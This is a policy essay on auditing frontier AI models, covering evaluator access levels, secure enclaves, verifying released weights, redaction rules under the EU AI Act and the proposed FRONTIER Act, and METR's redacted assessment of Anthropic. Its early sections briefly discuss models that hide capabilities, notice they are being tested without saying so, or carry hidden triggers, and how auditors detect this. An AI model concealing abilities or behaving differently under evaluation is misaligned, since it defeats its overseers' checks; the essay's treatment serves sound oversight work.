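Access to **output probabilities** saves auditors a lot of testing. Before a model picks each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance of that exact answer. If a model would produce a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, 300 ordinary queries have a 97% chance of missing it, but an auditor with the probabilities can calculate its chance directly. However, the auditor has to know which answer to look for, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

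The scores a model gives to possible next tokens also reveal part of its design. The model computes them by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a large table. If the list has 10,000 entries, the scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways, however many tokens there are to score. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those ways and learn the length of the list, which developers tend to keep secret. An interface that returns only the few highest probabilities makes this harder.

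Fine-tuning helps auditors when a model may have an ability that it doesn't show in tests. If a model does badly on a hacking test and then does well after training on a handful of worked examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Fine-tuning also shows how easily a customer with the same tools could remove the model's refusals.

White-box inspection could help with models that recognise they are being tested but don't say so. An auditor can record the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while the model makes honest and dishonest statements, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The auditor can then run the classifier during an ordinary test. The classifier may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

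Most of the evidence that this works comes from models with published weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators get direct access to weights for such work, but mainly those with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Both accounts can be true if most of those evaluators are insiders.

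**Custody** adds fairly little to white-box inspection. It keeps the auditor's tests private and lets the auditor repeat them after the developer retires the model, but it also exposes the developer to every weakness in the auditor's security, so a law should rarely require it.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving auditors more access when the stakes are higher. They consider black-box access enough for minor updates if it includes the model's written reasoning and a version without refusals. For large gains in ability, they would add access to probabilities and fine-tuning, which they think is "clearly within reach" for leading developers today. They would add white-box inspection when a decision to deploy the model depends on the result. They also argue that one kind of access can't replace another, because a hidden trigger may be almost impossible to find by querying a model, however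 many documents the auditor has read.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without saying which of these levels it means. In practice, evaluators' access depends on the developer. The UK institute had versions without refusals when it tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, but it had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has no legal power to demand access to either model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

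### Reading rooms, isolated computers and logged connections

In a **reading room**, auditors hand in their phones, read documents on the developer's computers with an escort nearby, and leave their notes behind. Other industries do this routinely, so it could start immediately. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the most secure option, but they expect governments to resist letting foreign evaluators into sensitive AI facilities. That resistance would hinder European audits of American developers.

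Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The other auditors then have to rely on their colleagues' judgement. Brundage and colleagues also propose AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share at all. This approach is much less mature, as METR and Redwood Research found when they relied on AI agents at OpenAI.

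An **isolated computer** has no connection to the outside world. The auditor brings in test code on a drive, the developer's staff scan it, the code runs on the same computer as the weights, and someone checks the results before they are released. The technology is well established, but debugging is slow because every correction has to arrive on a drive. If the auditor needs a connection, the developer can limit its speed. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days of continuous traffic, which any competent monitor should notice. But a speed limit doesn't protect a training recipe, which may fit on one page.

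A **logged remote interface** keeps the weights on the developer's servers and gives the auditor a temporary account limited to agreed operations, such as queries, fine-tuning or reading selected activations. The system records every command, and the account expires when the audit ends. These interfaces are mature for queries and workable for fine-tuning, but still experimental for deeper inspection of the largest models.

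All three methods protect the developer much better than the auditor, because the tests run on the developer's machines, where the developer could record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) finds the same imbalance in most proposals for secure evaluation. A developer can promise not to record the tests, and may well keep that promise, but the auditor has no easy way to check.

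### Secure enclaves and two-way secrecy

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. It can hold the developer's model and the auditor's tests at the same time. Trask and colleagues explain how this works.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's digital signature.
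2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software it loads and signs the list. Engineers call this signed list an attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor each compare those fingerprints with the software they expect. They also check that the chip has signed a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
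5. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Both sides approve the run and send in their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

Both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the company hosting the computer won't work together to break the protection.

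OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how it tried the method in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic. The trial used only public material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions.

A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on the market. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The model processed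 the prompts in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot mainly shows that the procedure can work with a company's real model. They put the computing overhead at under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

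They also admit to some important gaps. Google could not rewrite all of its software to use only functions from an open list, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't check the fingerprint of the enclave's operating system because they couldn't rebuild the system exactly. Google also owned the model, hosted the computer, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation. A mandatory audit should use a host that doesn't belong to the developer and have someone else verify the attestation.

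Model size is another limit. The pilot's chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues list protected clusters of many chips as their next step. Enclaves also have security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype, cites several published attacks on them. Its design lets users stop trusting a version of the software once someone finds a flaw, which protects later audits but doesn't help if the weights have already been stolen.

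For now, enclaves are ready for question-and-answer tests of smaller models and promising for larger ones. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a simpler alternative, in which both sides give their secrets to a trusted third party. A government laboratory could be that third party, but it would then hold the weights.

Under two-way secrecy, the developer can't see the tests, so it can't point out a faulty question or notice that an auditor is misusing the model. As a check, the auditor could disclose a random sample of the questions after the audit and retire them, or let a second auditor review the whole set.

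**Encrypted computation** would in theory remove the need to trust the chip. One version splits each secret number into random-looking shares held by separate computers. Two computers might hold the number 7 as 52 and −45, and neither can learn the secret from its own share. Adding two secrets is easy, because each computer adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires the computers to exchange messages, and a 500-billion-weight model that uses all its weights needs about 500 billion multiplications per token. Another version, homomorphic encryption, does arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. Regulators should not build an audit scheme around either method yet.

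### Proving that the released model is the tested one

A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that two files are identical, but it can't show which file the developer's servers are running. A dishonest developer could submit the audited model's fingerprint and serve customers a different model.

In a sound procedure, the developer fingerprints the weights, filters, standing instructions and tool settings before the first test, and lodges the fingerprints with the regulator. The auditor recomputes them from the files it tests and includes the results in its report. On the day of release, the production servers generate new fingerprints, and the auditor compares all three sets. It repeats the comparison at random times afterwards, since the developer could swap the model after release. Tlaie and Farrell suggest recording such fingerprints on a blockchain, but a dated copy in the regulator's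 safe would serve the same purpose.

The production servers are the weak point because the developer controls them. If the servers run in enclaves, their chips can sign the fingerprints themselves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that works roughly like this. The service publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions its servers may run. If servers lack this protection, an inspector can pick a few at random and compute the fingerprints on the spot.

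A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger still. It would prove mathematically that a particular answer came from the fingerprinted weights, while revealing nothing else about them. Researchers have proposed such schemes but have not yet shown that they work for the largest models.

Auditors can also check from outside, with little effort, whether the released model is the one they audited. During the audit, they save the model's output probabilities for 1,000 prompts. After release, they send the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't tell the prompts come from auditors. Small differences in the probabilities are normal because computers round numbers differently, but large ones suggest a different model. This works only if the public interface returns probabilities. Otherwise, auditors have to compare many sampled answers.

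A release can fail the fingerprint test even when the developer is honest. Developers often store the weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely but the behaviour only slightly. The developer should register each of these versions, and the auditor should rerun a sample of the tests on it. Anyone who finds a mismatch should ask the developer about it before alleging fraud.

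### What auditors must keep secret

Contracts usually cover risks that technical safeguards can't. A non-disclosure agreement can list the protected material, set penalties and require the auditor to report a suspected breach within a day. Tlaie and Farrell also recommend training with simulated breaches, and they warn that secrecy clauses must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An agreement should therefore let an auditor report an imminent danger to the regulator without asking the developer first.

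An audit firm with several clients needs internal barriers. Staff who have seen one developer's training methods could wait six months before doing white-box work for a competitor, while colleagues who only query models could move freely between clients. This would keep most of a small workforce available. Staff who know release dates should also be barred from trading AI companies' shares.

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would leave most of these details to regulations. But it would require each independent verification organisation (IVO) to keep its unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. These records would help anyone who later investigates a bad assessment, but they would also give thieves a reason to attack every IVO, since a firm with three clients would hold years of secrets from all of them. An encrypted archive that opens only with two keys,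 one held by the regulator, would reduce the risk.

The bill's immunity for IVOs might even cover a leak. Read broadly, it could protect an IVO from liability for an attack that used information stolen from its carelessly secured systems. Congress could fix this by excluding security breaches from the immunity.

### The FRONTIER Act's two access clauses

The U.S. House of Representatives text has one access clause for the auditors who check each large developer's compliance and another for IVOs.

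| | Compliance auditors of large developers | IVOs assessing very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Timely access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Much the same, on request |
| Limits the developer may set | Security protocols, including bans on taking notes, copying or removing material, and a requirement to work on site | "Reasonable" protocols that are "narrowly tailored" |
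| Permitted reasons | Trade secrets and business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and business information |
| Reporting of limits | No specific duty; the report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed | The report must describe any material limit |

The IVO clause is better for the auditor. "Narrowly tailored" means a developer would have to fit each restriction to a particular secret. The developer could keep an IVO from copying the weights, but would struggle to justify banning notes on a staff training manual. Under the compliance clause, the developer could apply the strictest rule to everything.

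However, the IVO clause mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information as grounds for restrictions. Read literally, it might not let a developer restrict the handling of a method for getting past a model's virus filters, which is dangerous whether or not it has commercial value. Congress should add public safety and national security to the permitted grounds and keep the requirement that restrictions be narrowly tailored.

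Very large developers need both kinds of audit, so both clauses would apply to them. One auditor could therefore be allowed to take notes on an incident log while another was forbidden to. If the same firm did both audits, it would be unclear which rule applied to its notes. Applying the IVO clause to both audits would solve this.

Neither clause specifies whether an auditor may see the model's probabilities, fine-tune it or inspect its activations. An auditor could argue that such access to "systems" is reasonably necessary, but the developer could disagree. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but collecting them requires a lawsuit, which would probably outlast the audit. The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce 30 days to settle disputes about redactions but sets no comparable procedure for disputes about access.

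### An access plan for a white-box audit

Suppose eight auditors have 30 days to examine an unreleased model with 500 billion weights. No current law requires the arrangement below, but it uses existing methods.

Three of the eight auditors may inspect the model's internals: a specialist in reading activations, an engineer and an expert on safeguards. All three have passed a background check, and none will do similar work for a competitor for six months. The other five use a remote interface to query versions of the model with and without safeguards. The developer provides two engineers, a security officer and a liaison who can get an answer from any department within a day.

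The three auditors work in a room with terminals connected to an isolated cluster that holds the weights. They leave their phones outside and can run their own code, but the system blocks any command that would copy the weights. They read documents in a room next door. A third room is for the auditors alone, so they can talk without the developer listening. Their notebooks have numbered pages and stay overnight in a safe that needs two keys, one held by the auditors and the other by the developer.

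The cluster is too large for today's enclaves, so the auditors treat every secret test they run there as exposed. They use disposable tests for the white-box work and keep their most valuable ones for a smaller model or a later audit with better protection.

The system logs who signs in, which files they open, what code they run and how much data leaves the cluster. The security officer sees the names, times and data volumes in real time. The content of the tests goes into a sealed log, which the auditors and the developer open together if something looks wrong. Each side keeps a copy so that neither can alter the record unnoticed.

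The auditors may take up to one megabyte of scores, charts and short written findings out of the building each day. That is about 500 pages of plain text, and over 30 days it adds up to 0.003% of the size of the weights. The security officer has one working day to object to an item and must name the secret it would reveal. The officer can have details removed, such as the number of layers in the model, but not conclusions.

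If the liaison can't resolve a disagreement, a technical official at the regulator decides within two working days, after seeing the disputed material on site if necessary. Time spent on the dispute doesn't count toward the audit's time limit, so the developer can't shorten the audit by arguing. If the developer ignores the decision, the auditor reports that it couldn't verify the related safety claim.

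When the audit ends, the auditors' accounts expire, the developer wipes their working files from the cluster, and the supporting evidence goes into the encrypted archive. A regulator may need that evidence to check a finding a year later, when the developer has retired the model.

### How security rules can starve an audit

A developer can formally grant every kind of access but set usage limits too low for the auditor to gather enough evidence. Suppose the auditor wants ten attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses two million tokens, for a total of one billion. If the developer, citing security, limits the account to 20 million tokens a day, the auditor can use only 400 million in 20 working days, which is enough for four attempts per task.

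If the model solves a task in 15% of attempts, cutting the number of attempts from ten to four lowers the chance of seeing at least one success from about 80% to 48%. The speed limit therefore makes the model look safer, and summarizing the result as "the auditor found no success on this task" would be accurate but misleading.

A ban on notes does similar damage. An auditor who reads 200 incident records and can't write anything down will remember the dramatic ones and may miss that a dozen minor ones have the same cause. The auditor also can't prove later what the records contained. Allowing notes but locking the notebooks in a safe on site protects the same secrets without these problems.

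The report should state each limit, who imposed it, the reason given and how it affected the result, because a general mention of "certain limitations on access" would give the regulator almost no information. In this example, it might explain that the daily limit allowed four attempts per task instead of the ten planned. The model could have failed all four attempts at a task it sometimes solves, so the auditors can't conclude that it lacks the ability.

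When financial auditors can't get enough evidence on one important matter, they qualify their opinion, and if the gaps affect the accounts as a whole, they decline to give one. An AI auditor should be able to do the same without losing its fee. The regulator could also compare audit reports across companies. If five developers let auditors take notes on a certain kind of document and a sixth doesn't, the regulator could ask the sixth to justify its rule before the next audit begins.

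## Deciding what the regulator and the public may see

An auditor's full report may contain a method for getting past a model's virus filter, details of how the developer trains its models, and the names of employees who complained about their managers. Publishing all of that would be reckless. But if only officials read the report, everyone else has to trust that the auditor investigated properly and that the officials acted on what they read.

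### Secret reports, redacted reports and public verdicts

Lawmakers could let only the developer, the auditor and the regulator read the report. They could require a public copy with the sensitive parts removed. Or they could have the auditor publish a short verdict, such as "safeguards adequate against biological misuse", and put the evidence in a secret annex.

| | Fully secret report | Redacted public report | Public verdict, secret annex |
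|---|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Learn nothing about the findings | Can see what the auditor tested and which weaknesses remain | Learn the result but not how close it was |
| Investors | Depend on what the company chooses or has to disclose | Can judge how serious a finding is | Get a clear signal that is hard to interpret |
| Researchers | Have nothing to check | Can check the methods and arithmetic that survive redaction | Can only compare the verdict with later events |
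| Other governments | Must negotiate access or repeat the work | Can reuse part of the work | Can rely on the verdict only if they trust the auditor |

Secrecy makes people more candid. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. AI developers don't face that risk, so there is less reason to hide the audit result itself.

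A verdict without the evidence behind it doesn't show whether a model scored just below a danger threshold or far below it, or whether the auditor barely looked. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks that publishing evidence makes it much easier to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. She also argues that competing companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists would bring different incentives, since an AI catastrophe could harm them but they gain less than company staff from moving fast.

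Cotra's argument is strongest for loss of control, where the methods are still unsettled, and weaker for biological tests, where the evidence may itself be dangerous. She also accepts some limits on disclosure, as when METR published its methodology for investigating the Hugging Face break-in but not the prompts it had used. A redacted report would suit most audits, with the auditor's verdict on the first page and the redacted material in a secret annex.

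### What the EU keeps secret

The AI Act, now in force, gives officials wide access and the public very little. The AI Office can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model through an interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

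Article 78 then requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code and public and national security. Under the EU treaties, officials' duty of professional secrecy continues after they leave their jobs. Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces what a thief could steal, but it could also prevent a regulator from comparing a developer's current claims with those from three years ago.

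The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an adequate confidentiality agreement. A British or American agency could therefore learn from a European investigation without anyone publishing the findings.

The voluntary Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) applies the same secrecy rules to what its signatories submit. It requires them to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The public gets only summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The developer may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and need not publish a summary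 for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Because the developer writes the summary, readers may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

A 2001 regulation lets people in the EU ask the Commission for its documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an audit, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A journalist might get part of a model report this way, but probably long after the model's release.

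### Assessment reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let both officials and the public see more. A licensed auditor (IVO) would send its full assessment to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to the developer at the same time. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

The U.S. House of Representatives text allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal information. The public copy must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. The Under Secretary may write standards for these justifications, and should require specific ones, such as "Two sentences on how testers got past the biological filter, removed for public safety." Readers would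 learn from that entry that the filter had failed, but would learn almost nothing from "Confidential material removed."

A developer may not withhold a finding because it is embarrassing, but it could often withhold one under "risk-prevention mechanisms", since any report of a broken filter is information about such a mechanism. The auditor can make this harder by describing the failure and the method that exposed it in separate sentences. If a filter failed in six of 300 attempts, the public can safely see that number once the developer has fixed the problem, even if the wording of the attempts stays secret permanently.

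**Disputed redactions.** The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in can challenge a redaction as overbroad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and may read the full text in private. If a developer received a report on 1 March, published it on 31 March and faced a challenge on 1 April, the decision would be due on 1 May, a third of the way to the next six-monthly report. The clause sets no deadline for restoring the text if the developer loses. Journalists, researchers and the auditor can't bring a challenge, even though the auditor knows best what is missing.

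**Access to the full text.** The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also demand the auditor's supporting materials. It is unclear which version of the report state attorneys general receive. One clause has the developer send them the redacted copy, while another lets them opt in to receive the unredacted reports that auditors submit. A state official with only the redacted copy would have to argue that a redaction is too broad without knowing what it covers.

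The five-year retention rule applies to the developer as well as the IVO. An investigator could use either set of records to check whether a redaction was honest, though by then the developer may have retired the model.

Two omissions in the bill could leave the public misinformed. The publication rule covers regular reports but not the supplemental report that an IVO must send when an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer holds, so the favorable report could stay on the developer's website for months after the auditor had withdrawn its finding. The developer also publishes the high-level summary, but the bill's ban on knowingly false statements by developers does not cover it, because the ban applies only to the transparency reports they issue with new models. Congress could fix both problems by requiring prompt publication of any supplemental report that reverses a finding and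 having the auditor write the summary.

**Freedom of information.** The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from an agency. The bill would exempt assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that auditors or developers disclose to the Under Secretary. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover the Attorney General's copies, and it doesn't affect state public-records laws. Existing exemptions for confidential business information and classified records would protect much of what the bill leaves out, but they might not protect a safety finding with no commercial value.

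The exemption may also have a technical flaw. Since 2009, federal law has required a statute that creates this kind of exemption to cite the paragraph that permits it, 552(b)(3), and the bill cites only section 552. A court might overlook this because Congress's intention is obvious, but adding "(b)(3)" to the citation would remove the doubt.

### Two conflicting clauses on compliance audits

The yearly compliance audit, which would apply to all large developers, has separate secrecy rules, and they don't fit together well.

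| Clause | What it requires | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 4(c)(4) | A redacted copy within 30 days | The public, the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and opted-in states |
| 4(c)(5) | Access on request to the report, redacted under 4(f) | The Under Secretary and the Attorney General |
| 4(f)(2)(C) | An unredacted copy of any publication that contains redactions | The Under Secretary |

The first two clauses give officials a redacted report that is already on the company's website by the time they ask for it. The last clause automatically gives the Under Secretary the full text of any report that a developer publishes "pursuant to this section", which includes the audit report.

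The most natural reading is that a developer must send the Under Secretary both versions, since this satisfies all three clauses. However, this reading makes 4(c)(5) almost redundant, and courts prefer readings that give every clause a purpose. A developer could therefore argue that 4(c)(5) is the specific rule for audit reports and that 4(f) requires unredacted copies only of other publications, such as the safety framework. If a court accepted this, no official would have a clear right to the full audit report.

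Even on the better reading, the Attorney General gets only the redacted text, which is odd because that is the federal official who would sue a developer for breaking its own framework. The grounds for redaction are similar to those for IVO reports, but section 4(f) lacks the words "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and has no procedure for challenging a redaction. Congress could fix most of these problems by applying the IVO rules on redaction and access to both kinds of report.

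The compliance rules are stricter about how long audit reports must be kept. A developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. A company that always has some model on the market could have to keep it indefinitely.

### Classified findings

A government test of whether a model helps with nuclear weapons may contain secrets, and even the score could reveal what officials are worried about. To read classified material in the United States, a person normally needs a security clearance and a reason to know the information. Clearances generally go only to citizens, so some of a developer's researchers can't get one. Private work can also fall under these rules, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information on nuclear weapons design regardless of who produces it. If a private auditor extracted a real design detail from a model, the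 auditor might not be able to include it in its ordinary report, and the developer couldn't legally pass it to the AI Office in Brussels.

The developer may not be able to see the test that decided its case. This can already happen with the classified cyber tests under the voluntary US executive order. Under a mandatory scheme, the developer could face a costly decision with no way to find out whether a software bug caused the result.

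In 2014 a US federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. The court didn't require the government to reveal classified evidence, so the same rule would help a developer little if the whole case against it rested on one secret test.

Under a fair procedure, the developer would be told the area of risk, the score and the threshold, and would receive some unclassified tasks of similar difficulty. A few of its employees with security clearance could examine the test, and a second government laboratory could repeat it. Britain sometimes uses "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of a client but usually can't discuss it with the client afterwards. They would be less useful here because they couldn't ask the developer's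 engineers what might have gone wrong.

Officials may also keep a test secret just to stop developers from training on it. In that case, they can show the developer the questions after the decision and write new ones for the next model.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a small incentive to keep its methods secret. The Secretary of Commerce must prepare a technical assessment before finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the department has published relevant methods. Officials who kept their methods classified could skip the assessment, though a final order would still have to include the factual basis for the finding.

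Officials could usually tell the public that a classified test took place, what kind of risk it concerned, and whether it changed the verdict.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent example of a heavily redacted report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. No law required the assessment, which METR carried out to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team spent more than eleven weeks inside the company, putting in the combined hours of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

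Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

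Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. If audit verdicts were public, news reports would regularly leave out such qualifications.

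#### What an outsider can conclude

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

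An outsider can conclude from this that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, since all these estimates are above 1, but the public evidence alone doesn't establish that the pace has doubled. Anyone who believes the figure is close to 2 is partly trusting METR's reading of evidence that nobody else can check. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

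Outsiders are even less able to assess METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They also can't tell how long the acceleration will last, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. A second expert opinion would be especially useful for such evidence.

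METR is easier to trust because it took no payment from Anthropic and was free to say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement adds only a little to their credibility, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind appearing to make fast progress.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public account in August differed from its private one. According to Brinsa, the public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. That figure is 1.5% below 2, a difference far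 smaller than the uncertainty. The public statement was defensible, but it probably reassured people more than the private one would have.

Only someone who has read both the full and public versions of a report can tell whether the public version is misleading, so a law should require the auditor to state whether it gives a fair impression of the full one. METR (2026) did something similar in March 2026, when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and included a section on the redactions in its review. But a developer can also leave sensitive evidence out of a report from the start, so that there is nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case in which Anthropic's February report had no marked redactions but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence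 out was appropriate. An auditor's duty should therefore cover omissions as well as redactions.

#### Who else should have seen the evidence

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If rivals could copy its methods, publication might speed up a race that many people consider dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything, and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In this case, METR could share its conclusions but not most of the best evidence.

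The risk of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the full text, but it doesn't justify withholding it from officials who would read it in confidence. The business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company.

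Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure, but sharing a report with a parliamentary committee is riskier than sharing it with a regulator that has secure rooms and trained staff. Parliamentary privilege also protects an MP who reveals a secret in a debate, so a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce. Anthropic could instead let a few committee members and a technical adviser read the report at Anthropic's offices. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could demand the full text of an IVO's assessment without negotiating.

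### Sorting ten findings

Suppose an auditor has examined a model and must decide who may see each of ten findings. "Regulator-only" findings go to officials in full. "Auditor-only" material stays in the auditor's files, where officials may inspect it but not copy it. The developer sees whatever it needs to fix a problem.

| Finding | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards are adequate for biological risks but not for cyberattacks | Public | Customers need the result, and it reveals no method |
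| 2. The model completed none of 60 network break-in tasks | Public | Researchers can work out the uncertainty from the number of tasks |
| 3. The developer allowed four attempts per task instead of ten | Public | Readers need to know how far to trust finding 2 |
| 4. Staff began using the model internally without a required safety approval | Public | It is embarrassing, but it is not a secret |
| 5. A server that holds the weights has an unrepaired security flaw | Regulator-only, then public in outline after the repair | Thieves could use it now |
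| 6. Internal data show how much AI speeds up the developer's research | Regulator-only; the public gets the estimate and its range | The details could help rivals |
| 7. The model scored above the threshold on a classified nuclear test | Regulator-only, for cleared officials | The score could reveal what the test measures |
| 8. A certain wording defeats the virus filter | Auditor-only | Officials need to know how serious it is and when the developer fixes it, but few need the wording |
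| 9. The auditor has 200 unused test questions | Auditor-only | They lose their value if they leak into training data |
| 10. A named engineer reported that a manager had cut a test short | Auditor-only for the name; the regulator gets the allegation | The engineer could face retaliation |

The developer would probably fight hardest over finding 4, perhaps by arguing that its approval process is a risk-prevention mechanism. The auditor could remove the details of the process and still publish that someone had skipped a step.

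Finding 7 conflicts with the public verdict. If the nuclear score is high enough to block the release, the verdict "adequate for biological risks but not for cyberattacks" leaves out the most important result. The auditor should add that a classified test also affected the decision, even if it can't name the test's subject.

Finding 10 would be hard to protect under the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General demand all the material supporting an assessment. The bill allows personal information to be redacted from the public copy but not from the officials' copy. An auditor could reduce the risk by using codes instead of names in its working papers and keeping the key separately, though officials might demand the key as well. Employees who know that officials could learn their names may tell the auditor less, so the law should let auditors withhold a source's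 name unless a court orders them to reveal it.

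## Turning the findings into a decision on release

An auditor can find that a model helps novices make pathogens and report it to every official entitled to know, without affecting the launch, if nobody is required to act on the report. An audit law therefore has to specify who decides on release, what standard they apply, and what happens if they miss the deadline for deciding.

### Four release rules

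| Rule | Who has to prove what | If the regulator is late | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides after reading the report | Nobody has to convince an official | Nothing changes | The EU's voluntary Code of Practice |
| Release goes ahead unless the regulator objects in time | The regulator must find grounds to object | The model launches | American drug trials, which may start 30 days after filing unless officials object |
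| Release needs approval | The developer must show that the model is acceptable | The model waits | New medicines, and China's filing system |
| Release is free, but officials can stop it later | The regulator must justify stopping it | The model stays on sale | Article 93 of the EU AI Act (in force); the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders (a bill) |

Letting the developer decide whether to release the model works better than one might expect when the findings could be used in court, because a company that ignored a written warning would have trouble defending itself. It works badly for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

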